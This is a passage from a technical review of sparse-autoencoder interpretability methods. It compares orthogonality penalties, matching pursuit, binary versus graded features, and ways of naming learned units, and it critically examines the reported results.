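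| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.371 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.490 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
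| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 |

Compared with BatchTopK, the penalty more than halved absorption and reduced explained variance by only 0.7 percentage points. The Matryoshka dictionaries had far less absorption still, despite slightly more overlap, but they explained less of the variance. Low overlap therefore isn't the only way to prevent absorption, or the most effective one.

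The other reported gains are less convincing. A second autoencoder rebuilt OrtSAE's directions less accurately from a few simpler ones. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the features are more basic, but nearly orthogonal directions are hard to build from one another whatever they represent, so the result mostly confirms that the penalty made the directions more orthogonal. OrtSAE was also better at removing spurious correlations, but Chanin's audit found this feature-deletion test, among others, unreliable. Automated interpretability scores were about the same for OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries.

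In one example, a BatchTopK feature fired only on the word "Queen". OrtSAE represented nearly the same direction as the sum of two features, one for that word and one for royal titles. A rule about royalty could use the royal-titles feature, whereas the BatchTopK feature would cover only queens.

A pairwise penalty can miss a feature that is a combination of several others. An equal mixture of 16 perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.25 with each, although together they reproduce it exactly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) therefore penalises features that a sparse combination of others can rebuild, instead of pushing all pairs apart equally. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) targets false readings more directly by making each feature's encoder direction perpendicular to the decoder directions of other features. It reports that this greatly reduced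 the number of dead features.

The angle between two directions also depends on the choice of inner product. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, but their cosine is 0.6 if the first coordinate counts four times as much as the second. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) finds features that are nearly orthogonal under a non-standard inner product. Penalizing ordinary cosines means assuming that the network's own coordinates give the right angles. There is little reason to assume this for the residual stream, because its axes have no special status.

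### Cleaner edits

Overlap matters most when someone changes a feature to see its effect. Adding 200 to the strength of one feature changes the projection onto another by 60 if their cosine is 0.3, but only by about 8 if it is 0.041. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the model's output. Under their assumptions, the bound grows in proportion to the average squared cosine, and it is higher for larger edits.

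To test the idea, they took an existing dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B and trained four versions of it further, three with orthogonality penalties of different strengths and one with no penalty. They then froze the directions, inserted each dictionary after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. All information had to pass through the dictionary, with only 20 features active at a time.

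They then found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men. For every ordered pair of names, they turned off the feature for the name in the problem and inserted the other name's feature at strength 200, which made 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests. Ideally, the model would solve the same problem with a different name. With the strongest penalty, the right new name appeared in 74.9 percent of answers, compared with 62.2 percent without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. Miller and colleagues saw the same pattern for names in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B.

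Measures of how much else had changed gave weaker support. One is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order after the edit:

| Penalty | Share of original tokens kept | Difference in active features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty, but the two weaker ones did worse on both measures. If less overlap always made edits cleaner, the results should improve steadily as the penalty gets stronger. Miller and colleagues consider the results for the weaker penalties inconclusive.

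The strongest penalty also left only about two thirds as many features in use. Some of the benefit may come from having fewer features, so a smaller dictionary without a penalty would be a useful control. The names were irrelevant to the answers. Editing a quantity or an operation would be a harder test, because the model would have to carry the change through its calculation.

The experiment shows that a model can work with a nearly orthogonal dictionary if allowed to adapt, but not that the original model stored its concepts that way. A penalty that makes features easier to edit could still make them describe the original model's own directions less accurately.

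### Near-orthogonality as a design rule

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use near-orthogonality to decide how many features should be active. They call a dictionary *ε*-quasi-orthogonal if no two of its directions have a cosine larger than *ε* in absolute value. If *ε* were zero, Pythagoras' theorem would give

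‖*x*‖² = Σ*f*ᵢ²

so the strengths, taken together, should be as long as the activation. Their method, top-AFA, adds features from strongest to weakest and stops where the two lengths match most closely.

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for real dictionaries. It bounds the relative error by *ε*(*n* − 1), and for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions the Welch bound makes this at least 169. The error bound is at least 1 for any dictionary with more features than dimensions, so the theorem can't put an upper limit on the strengths in such a dictionary. Summing over only the active features would give a more useful estimate.

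In practice, the method kept far too many features. On layer 6 of GPT-2, its best version had a normalised error of 0.000164 with 2,037 active features. BatchTopK had almost the same error, 0.000165, with 1,024. The layer has 768 dimensions, so its own axes would reproduce every activation perfectly with fewer numbers than either dictionary used. When Lee and colleagues weakened the term that matches the lengths, the number of active features fell to 315, but the error rose to 0.132, about twice that of an ordinary TopK dictionary with 32 active features. The method removes the need to choose *k* but makes the result depend on the weight of this term.

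Lee and colleagues also compare the largest cosine between features in existing dictionaries with a limit known to be achievable, √(20 ln *n* / *d*). For 12,288 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.50. They report that trained dictionaries often exceed it and call those that do unreliable. But a dictionary of this size has about 75 million pairs of features, and one pair of near-duplicates is enough to exceed the limit. The largest cosine is therefore a poor summary of the whole dictionary, although it is a good warning of ambiguity.

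### When concepts really overlap

Spaniels and terriers share fur, four legs and a tail, so a network might reasonably give them similar directions. These methods treat such overlap as a defect, but forcing the directions apart would make the dictionary tidier while hiding a similarity that the network uses.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are bad at revealing such overlap because they compute all strengths in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that one step is guaranteed to find the right features only if the directions overlap little. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on artificial data with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, 16 active at a time. Mixing a large shared component into every direction made standard designs unstable, and more than 95 percent of the features could stop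 activating. So low overlap among learned features is weak evidence that the network's own features are nearly orthogonal.

Matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, picks features one after another:

1. Project what remains of the activation onto every direction.
2. Choose the feature with the largest reading and use that reading as its strength.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution and repeat.

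The earlier activation (3, 4) has readings of 5, 3 and 4 on the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Matching pursuit chooses the first direction at strength 5. Subtracting this leaves nothing, so the false readings of 3 and 4 disappear. Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder, MP-SAE, that learns its dictionary while encoding activations this way.

The procedure is greedy, so it can assign too much strength to a feature it chooses early. Suppose the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The readings are 2.6 and 2.2, so the first feature gets a strength of 2.6 instead of 2. The second then gets 0.64 instead of 1.

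On handwritten digits, MP-SAE reconstructed images better than four ordinary designs with the same number of active features. It first used features resembling whole digits, then refined the reconstruction with features resembling pen strokes. To measure overlap, Costa and colleagues added up each feature's cosines with groups of others and took the largest total. The features in MP-SAE's full dictionary overlapped more than those in the ordinary dictionaries, but the features it chose for any one image overlapped less. This combination suits dictionaries with near-synonyms, because two of them rarely appear in the same explanation.

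*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by the same group, explains why this might suit concepts arranged in a tree. It defines conditional orthogonality, under which features at different levels, such as "mammal" and whatever distinguishes a pig from other mammals, are perpendicular, while features at the same level may overlap. The group tested this on 20 artificial concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children of three of those parents. ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries merged children with their parents. Matryoshka kept the levels apart but incorrectly gave siblings negative cosines. MP-SAE recovered both relationships when siblings overlapped a little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly.

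The artificial data had exactly the structure that MP-SAE favours, so this test shows that ordinary autoencoders can miss such a structure but doesn't show that networks contain it. On four real vision models, including CLIP, MP-SAE explained more variance with the same number of features. When the group trained dictionaries on CLIP's outputs for images and captions together, most features of ordinary dictionaries responded only to images or only to captions, while many of MP-SAE's responded to both. These results are promising, but better reconstruction doesn't establish that the hierarchy exists in the networks.

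MP-SAE also makes features harder to interpret individually. Whether a pen-stroke feature is active depends on which digit the procedure chose first and how much of the stroke that digit already covered. So a rule's condition "no horizontal stroke" could be true of an image that has one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* doesn't present MP-SAE as generally better and warns that its greedy choices may fail in very noisy data.

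Directions in ordinary dictionaries overlap less than those in MP-SAE's and more than those in dictionaries trained with an orthogonality penalty. This explains how Costa and colleagues can find that ordinary dictionaries favour near-orthogonality, while Miller and colleagues find that features don't become orthogonal without a penalty. A mild penalty is fairly well justified for editing a model or writing rules with negation, where false readings do the most harm. But when the aim is to discover how a network relates its concepts, a penalty fixes part of the answer in advance.

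### Codes made of neurons

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose a discrete account of near-orthogonality. In their theory, called feature channel coding, a network represents a feature by a particular set of neurons, called its code. Different codes can share neurons.

If each code contains *w* neurons with equal weights and two codes share *s* of them, their cosine is *s*/*w*. Two codes of 16 neurons that share one neuron have a cosine of about 0.06, so codes that share few neurons are nearly orthogonal. A layer of 512 neurons can have at most 1,090 codes of 16 neurons if no two codes share more than one neuron, because each pair of neurons can then belong to only one code. If two codes may share two neurons, the limit rises to about 39,700, but the largest cosine doubles to 0.125.

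Interference also becomes countable. Suppose a reader treats a feature as present only if all 16 of its neurons are on. If no two codes share more than one neuron, at least 16 other features must be active to switch on its whole code by accident. With graded readings, a few strong features can cause a false alarm.

Adler and colleagues used the theory to work out how several small networks compute logical functions, by looking at the signs of the weights without recording any activations. These networks had logical tasks, so it is much less clear whether large language models or image classifiers use such codes.

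The simplest code is a kernel symbol, which uses one neuron instead of 16. No two kernel symbols share a neuron, so they are exactly orthogonal. However, any unrelated pattern that activates the kernel also makes its symbol true.

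## Graded amounts or on and off

A researcher can isolate the effect of losing strengths by using learned directions and the same number of active features in both cases, and changing only whether an active feature has a strength or is simply on.

### What strengths cost in bits

Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 features and 32 of them are active on an input. An on/off explanation only has to identify the active ones. The number of possible sets is

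C(4096, 32) = 4096! / (32! × 4064!)

and its base-2 logarithm is about 266, so 266 bits are enough to name any set. Giving each active feature an 8-bit strength, which allows 256 levels, adds 32 × 8 = 256 bits. Strengths therefore make up almost half of the 522-bit explanation.

A comparison at equal *k* thus gives the graded explanation about twice as much information. With roughly the same 522 bits, an on/off explanation could name 72 active features. A person may still prefer 32 names with rough amounts to 72 names alone, and bits don't measure that preference. People also don't need 256 levels. Two bits per feature would add only 64 bits and still distinguish slight activation from strong activation.

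### Trading error against length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn this kind of count into a way of choosing a dictionary. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend by sending the active features and, once, the decoder that turns features back into activations. The description length is the number of bits this takes. Over a large dataset the decoder's share becomes negligible, and the cost per input is at most about

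*L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*)

where *L*₀ is the number of active features, *B* the bits per strength and *D* the width of the dictionary. For the example above this gives 32 × (8 + 12) = 640 bits. The bound exceeds 522 because it also pays for the order in which the features are listed, which carries no information.

Description length is meaningful only at a fixed error, because the shortest message is an empty one, which reconstructs nothing. The researcher therefore first sets a tolerance for either the reconstruction error or the substitution loss. They then train several dictionaries that meet it, lower the precision of the feature strengths until the error exceeds the tolerance, and choose the dictionary with the shortest description. On handwritten digits, about 5 bits per active feature were enough. Rounding to that precision changed the squared error by about 0.0001, and the tolerance was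 0.0150.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the bound gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but this comparison favors the dictionary, which explains only 93 percent of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the extreme case of one feature for every possible 128-token text and give its description length as 13,993 bits. That figure comes from multiplying the two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, so their conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin.

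For handwritten digits, among dictionaries with the same error, the method selected the one that gave the shortest description. Its features resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries with more active features learned small fragments of digits, and much wider ones with fewer active features learned what looked like whole memorised digits.

Description length can also settle when a combination deserves its own feature. If an on/off feature is active with probability *p*, sending its state takes on average

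*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. Let two concepts each appear on 10 percent of inputs. If they are independent, two features cost 0.938 bits per input. Three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", cost 0.954 bits, so the split isn't worth it. If the concepts appear together on 8 percent of inputs, the three features cost 0.685 bits and the split pays. Counting active features would favour splitting in both cases.

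A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each feature separately and then combine the meanings. On/off and graded features can both meet this requirement, so the number of bits alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Training with and without strengths

Quirke and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained SAEs and skip-transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, with 16 to 128 active features. The binary versions have one extra step:

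*ŷ* = *D* Binarise(TopK(*Ex* + *b*)) + *c*

The step turns every positive value into 1 and everything else into 0. (The skip-transcoders also keep their linear term.) The step's slope is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training would get no signal through it. The usual remedy, a straight-through estimator, uses the hard step to compute the output but the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to adjust the weights.

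The motive for binarising features was that an ordinary feature can respond to different things at different strengths. One skip-transcoder feature fired inside the documentation of Python code at strengths in the top 70% of its range, but in unrelated text at lower strengths. A description based on its strong activations would be wrong about the weak ones. A binarised feature is only on or off, so its meaning can't vary with strength.

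The results are averages over three seeds. Binary coders explained less of the variance than continuous ones and raised the substitution loss more. On plain fuzzing scores, binary skip-transcoders matched or beat continuous ones at every layer and every *k*, but the binary versions were often worse once Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often features fire. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no continuous feature fired on more than 10 percent.

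The weighted result is less certain than the plain one because they scored only 100 features per layer. In a dictionary of 4,096 features with 32 active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 128. If a sample of 100 includes one feature that fires on half of all tokens, that feature gets about 39 percent of the weight, although it accounts for only 1.6 percent of firings in the full dictionary. The score then depends heavily on whether the sample includes such a feature.

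The reversal also disappeared in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B. These *F*₁ scores come from a single seed with *k* = 32, averaged over four layers:

| Score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, plain | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features do better in every row. But the continuous coder's detection scores only match the 0.67 that a judge would get by calling every passage active, which suggests a problem with either the features or the judging. The larger model's coders were trained with a different optimiser from the smaller model's skip-transcoders. Model size, optimiser and chance could each explain why the weighted results differ.

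Binary coders did best on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept. The table shows accuracy in percent for skip-transcoders on the smaller model, with standard errors over three seeds. "Grouped" coders divide their features into *k* groups and switch on the largest in each. Fine-tuned coders had extra training to make the model's output match the original.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, grouped | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
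|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 64.0 ± 0.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 1.5 |
| 18 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | 76.8 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

In Quirke and colleagues' table, binary coders without fine-tuning did better than continuous ones in three of four layers, although they write that binary coders did worse until fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changed little except in layer 0, where the plain binary coder was about 5 points behind. Most of these concepts are either present or absent, so binary features may simply suit the task.

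They also tested whether clear features affect the model's loss more than unclear ones. They sorted the features of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into bins with about the same number of firings, and set one bin at a time to zero. Zeroing either of two bins of very clear features raised the loss the most, but the other bins had nearly the same effect as one another, whatever their scores. Someone who reads only the clear features would therefore miss much of what the transcoder contributes to the model.

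### Does ambiguity move when it is suppressed?

Quirke and colleagues infer from the very frequent units that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate. They say they suspect, but cannot prove, that the information once carried by weak activations moved into units that fire on everything.

A simpler process could produce the same units. Suppose a layer stores an amount from 0 to 7 along one direction. A graded feature can represent the amount with one number, while on/off units can represent it with binary digits worth 4, 2 and 1, so that 5 is 4 + 1. If all amounts are equally common, each unit is on half the time. The unit worth 1 is on for every odd amount, and its meaning would be hard to guess from examples. The layer stores a single quantity here, not a mix of unrelated concepts. The units are hard to interpret separately because the on/off code splits that quantity into binary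 digits.

If the frequent units work like digits, they encode graded amounts rather than several unrelated concepts, and the solution would be to represent those few quantities with continuous features. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features because different concepts suit different kinds. If the units instead hold unrelated leftovers, a mixed dictionary wouldn't make them clearer. A researcher could test this by training a continuous coder and a binary one on the same layer, then checking whether the frequent binary units predict the strengths of a few continuous features or only the weak activations of many unrelated ones.

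Graded dictionaries also have dominant units. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, 3.3 percent of the features supplied half of the total activation. A dominant feature that fires rarely has little effect on frequency-weighted scores.

### A penalty on common units

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on/off features with no dense units and no significant extra loss. Both claims seem to contradict the results on SmolLM2, but the training objectives and comparisons differed.

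Their autoencoder switches a unit on whenever its reading is zero or more, so no fixed *k* limits how many are on. Sparsity comes from an entropy penalty on each batch of 512 activations:

penalty = −Σ *r*ᵢ log₂ *r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the share of the batch on which unit *i* is on. A unit that is on half the time adds 0.5, and one that is on 1 percent of the time adds 0.07. A second penalty discourages units from switching on together. TopK training limits the number of active features on each input but doesn't care if the same unit is active on all of them, whereas the entropy penalty discourages exactly that. In a test on artificial activations, made by adding up a random selection of *r* perpendicular directions, the entropy of the trained code came out close to the true value of *r* bits. The method thus works when the data really consist of on/off parts.

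On Llama 3.2, a family of small language models from Meta, the comparison covered several kinds of autoencoder. These are the reconstruction losses on held-out data and the interpretability scores for two baselines and the binary version:

| Model and layer | Loss: ReLU SAE | Loss: TopK SAE | Loss: binary | Score: ReLU SAE | Score: TopK SAE | Score: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.216 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
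| 1B, layer 9 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.232 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.195 | 0.389 | 0.324 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.289 | 0.402 | 0.308 |

The binary loss was 30 times that of the ReLU SAE in layer 9 and over 1,000 times in layer 14. The ReLU SAE had only a very weak sparsity penalty, so it may have done so well by keeping many features active. But the binary loss was also 1.3 to 2 times that of the TopK SAE in every row, even though the TopK SAE could use just 15 features and the binary code, which had no fixed limit on active units, may have used far more. These figures are inconsistent with the claim of no significant extra loss.

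All these losses measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. Cho and colleagues did not report substitution loss, the main test on SmolLM2, so we can't tell from their results how much worse the language model would predict text using the rebuilt activation.

One of their side experiments suggests that the loss is considerable. To compress activations, they stored only the units that differed from their usual values. This preserves the whole on/off code, so any error comes from the autoencoder itself. With their default settings, the rebuilt activations had cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.82 with the originals (angles of about 47 to 35 degrees). The text came from books, while the training data were more varied, which may have worsened the result somewhat.

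The claim about dense units is better supported. In layer 11, none of the binary units fired very often, while some features in the ordinary SAEs did. But some ambiguity remained. The binary version had more high-scoring and more low-scoring features, and its average score was lower than the TopK SAE's in all five layers. Cho and colleagues argue that the low-scoring features are real but too complex to describe from single tokens. Their results fit the idea that suppressed ambiguity reappears elsewhere, in many rare units instead of a few common ones, but they fit equally well with the autoencoder having learned some useless units.

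The counts of interpretable features also call for caution. In layer 11 the binary version had 3,882 and the TopK SAE had 2,540, but a feature counted as interpretable if its score was above zero, which takes only one "yes" from the judge. The judge also saw only tokens on which the feature was active, so a description as vague as "common words" could score highly even if it fit the inactive tokens equally well.

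In a further experiment, Cho and colleagues reintroduced gradation in small steps by combining groups of bits into one number, so that two bits give a unit four levels (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1). In layer 11, with the number of decoded units held constant, the loss fell from 0.0110 with one bit to 0.0077 with two, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four. The second bit accounted for three quarters of the total improvement. The average interpretability score rose slightly, from 0.360 with one bit to 0.371 with two and 0.391 with three. If this holds for other layers, an explanation that distinguishes absent, slight, moderate and strong would avoid much of the added loss from on/off units without needing exact strengths.

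### Categories and quantities

Whether activation strengths matter depends on the prediction task. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) trained small networks on 73 classification and 48 regression tasks with tabular data. Each network had one hidden layer, up to 256 times as wide as the input, and kept at most a tenth of its units active. In classification, replacing the active units' values with 1 did not measurably change median accuracy at any width. In regression, where the answer is a number, the same replacement lowered the median *R*² (the share of variance explained) by 0.010 to 0.037, depending on the width.

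Sparsity was part of the reason. A dense ReLU layer lost about 0.4 points of classification accuracy when its units became on/off, though only at the two greatest widths. When few units are active, knowing which ones are active already provides a lot of information, as the 266 bits above suggest. However, the networks learned their on/off units from labelled examples, so training could produce units that worked well without strengths. An explanation has to describe the values that a finished network already uses.

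Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, measured the loss for reconstruction. They took 127,600 news items and the vector of 1,024 numbers that an embedding model, a network that turns a text into one vector, assigned to each. They then described every vector with only 16 features, about six of them active:

| Description | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with graded strengths | 21.6% |
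| The same features read as on/off, with a refitted decoder | 14.1% |
| Features trained as on/off | 16.1% |

Replacing the features' strengths with on/off values lost about a third of what the autoencoder explained, even after the decoder had adjusted to the change. Training on/off features from the start recovered roughly a quarter of this loss. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because Iacus and Qi also used a more flexible encoder and let the number of active features vary. Sixteen features are also far fewer than the vector's 1,024 dimensions, while dictionaries for explaining layers usually have more features than dimensions.

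Their on/off features kept more of the information a classifier uses. A linear classifier identified the topic of a news item with 91.1 percent balanced accuracy from all 1,024 numbers and 85.6 percent from the 16 on/off features. In a version with 32 features, allowing more of them to be active improved reconstruction but lowered this accuracy, so features that reconstruct an activation better can still be worse at separating the classes that matter to a reader.

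Researchers studying on/off codes more widely have not settled on a best method. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) compares existing families by how faithfully they preserve their input, and leaves open the challenge of finding one that satisfies both of the paper's quality measures.

### Features that behave like switches

All these methods impose on/off values from outside. If a network's features already acted like switches, binarising them would lose little. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in Dora-VAE, which compresses three-dimensional shapes into sets of vectors and rebuilds them. They trained an ordinary SAE with graded strengths on these vectors, with an average of eight of its 512 features active.

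Many features stood for a position along one axis. Each feature's strength was high within one or more stripes and low elsewhere, rather than rising steadily along the axis. When Miao and colleagues gradually removed such a feature, parts of the shape disappeared from one place and appeared in another instead of sliding between the two.

They then repeated this on 53,000 objects, removing 16 features from each in steps of 5 percent, for a total of 848,000 removals. The error tended to stay nearly flat, rise quickly within a short interval and flatten out again. If the network used strengths as amounts, the error should have risen roughly in step with the share of strength removed. The jump was sharpest for the features with the largest effects, and for these it typically came when about half the strength was gone. Among features with small effects, the jump came earlier for some and later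 for others.

The curve shows how the rest of the network responds to a feature, which we need to know to explain the network's behaviour. But Dora-VAE predicts whether each point in space lies inside the shape, so its output is itself close to on/off, and a sharp response could come from this output even if the feature represents a graded amount. The network also receives encoded positions, and this encoding may account for the stripes. Miao and colleagues studied a single model and left other models and kinds of data to future work.

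Evidence from language models, however, supports graded amounts. The judge in Zhang and Wang's ranking test did far better than chance, so the strength of many features has a meaning that words can convey. A dictionary could contain both graded and on-off features, and the removal test would show which ones behave as on-off.

### Binarising a finished dictionary

Many researchers switch to on/off values only after training, when they need inputs for a classifier or a rule. The simplest method is to count a feature as on if its strength is above zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses this method to find features that support a whole task rather than particular words. It keeps a feature if it is on in at least 90 percent of the examples and in nearly all groups of similar prompts. This left between 4 and 78 features, depending on the task and the type of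 SAE. The paper warns against comparing these counts between SAE types, because they differ in how many features they activate.

With a threshold of zero, a trace counts the same as a strong presence. The invented street photograph from the opening comparison had the strengths crowd 0.9, shopfront 0.6, parked car 0.4 and grass 0.1. If every positive strength counts as on, grass is present and the rule "if crowd and no grass, then street" fails. With a threshold of 0.5 the rule works, but the parked car counts as off. Thresholding also changes the weighted sum for "street". With the weights 2, 1.5, 1 and −3, the graded score was 2.8, but it becomes 1.5 with a threshold of zero and 3.5 with a threshold of 0.5.

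Text adds another complication because each token has its own list of strengths. According to Quirke and colleagues, Gallifant and others keep the strongest features at each token, add up their strengths over the whole text and count a feature as on if its total exceeds 1. A feature that fires six times at 0.2 is therefore on, while one that fires once at 0.9 is off. Longer texts tend to have more features on because they have more tokens. The scale of the strengths also matters, so a threshold of 1 can be strict for one dictionary and lenient for another. A classifier can partly compensate by learning which features are reliable, but there is no such correction when someone reads a rule literally.

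Replacing a feature's varying strength with a single value causes far more error for some features than for others. The best single value is the feature's average strength when active, and the remaining error is the variance around that average. For a feature with strengths of 4, 5 and 6, replacing all three with 5 leaves an error of only 2.6 percent of the mean squared strength. For a feature with strengths of 1, 5 and 9, the average is also 5, but the error is 30 percent. If the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, these errors add up to the total increase in reconstruction error. A researcher can therefore calculate in advance which features can be binarised with little error, and keep the strengths of the others.

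A decision tree that receives graded strengths can choose a separate threshold each time it uses a feature, so one rule might require a "crowd" strength above 0.2 and another a strength above 0.7. This preserves some of the gradation and can separate a few bystanders from a packed square. But the reader then has to learn what "crowd above 0.7" looks like, and a description of the whole feature won't cover that.

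## Naming the units and testing whether people understand them

Rule learners and autoencoders identify their units by number, as in "kernel 137" or "feature 2,545". Someone has to replace these numbers with words to make the explanation readable. Naming can fail because the unit has no single meaning or because the name doesn't describe the meaning it has.

### Naming a unit from the images that activate it

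The simplest method is to name a kernel after what its most strongly activating images have in common, as Townsend and colleagues did with ERIC. But photographs of crowds also tend to show buildings and pavement, so a person has to guess whether the kernel responds to the crowd, the buildings or the pavement. The strongest examples can also look more consistent than those that activate the kernel less. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into ten equal intervals and looked at random examples from each.

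Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the naming in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had outlined and labelled more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. They enlarged each kernel's map to the size of the image, kept the positions with the top 0.5 percent of the kernel's values, and compared these with the outlines:

IoU = (pixels in both the kernel's area and the concept's) / (pixels in either)

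IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose that, over all images, a kernel's strongest positions cover 1,000 pixels, grass covers 4,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The IoU is the 600 shared pixels divided by the 4,400 that belong to either, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues named a kernel after its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. In this example, 193 shared pixels would be enough, and the kernel's other 807 could show anything else. A kernel can therefore get a clear name and still be polysemantic. The method also can't name a concept that nobody has outlined in the images.

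### Names from an ontology, a word list or a language model

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, named neurons by concept induction, a form of logical search. They trained an image classifier on ten kinds of scene and examined the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. These are not kernels, but each has one value per image, like a kernel's norm in ERIC. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80 percent of its maximum, and the negative examples were those that reached at most 20 percent. A program then searched an ontology, here a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia, for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. It scored each candidate by its coverage:

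coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / (all examples)

Coverage is misleading when a neuron rarely fires. With 3 positive and 997 negative images, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.997. The name "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999 for one neuron, but none of the new pictures that Dalal and colleagues found for this name activated the neuron.

They compared concept induction with two other methods. The first, CLIP-Dissect (2023), uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image, then picks the word whose scores best track the neuron's activations. For the second, they gave GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, the lists of objects in positive and negative images and asked what set the positive ones apart.

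They tested each name by searching for it on Google Images. In the table, the first number after each name is the percentage of the resulting images that activated the neuron. The second is the percentage for images found with the same method's other names.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk: 89 / 29 | restaurants: 32 / 34 | street scene: 92 / 30 |
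| 16 | mountain, bushes: 87 / 25 | bathroom: 2 / 32 | urban landscape: 74 / 28 |
| 43 | central reservation: 96 / 85 | highways: 100 / 62 | outdoor urban scene: 91 / 58 |
| 49 | footboard, chain: 89 / 67 | bedroom: 96 / 56 | bedroom: 96 / 36 |

For neuron 1, the names "crosswalk" and "street scene" did about equally well, so this test can't show whether the neuron detects a crosswalk or a whole street. Neuron 16 responded to most pictures of mountains with bushes and to most urban landscapes, which suggests that neither name is complete.

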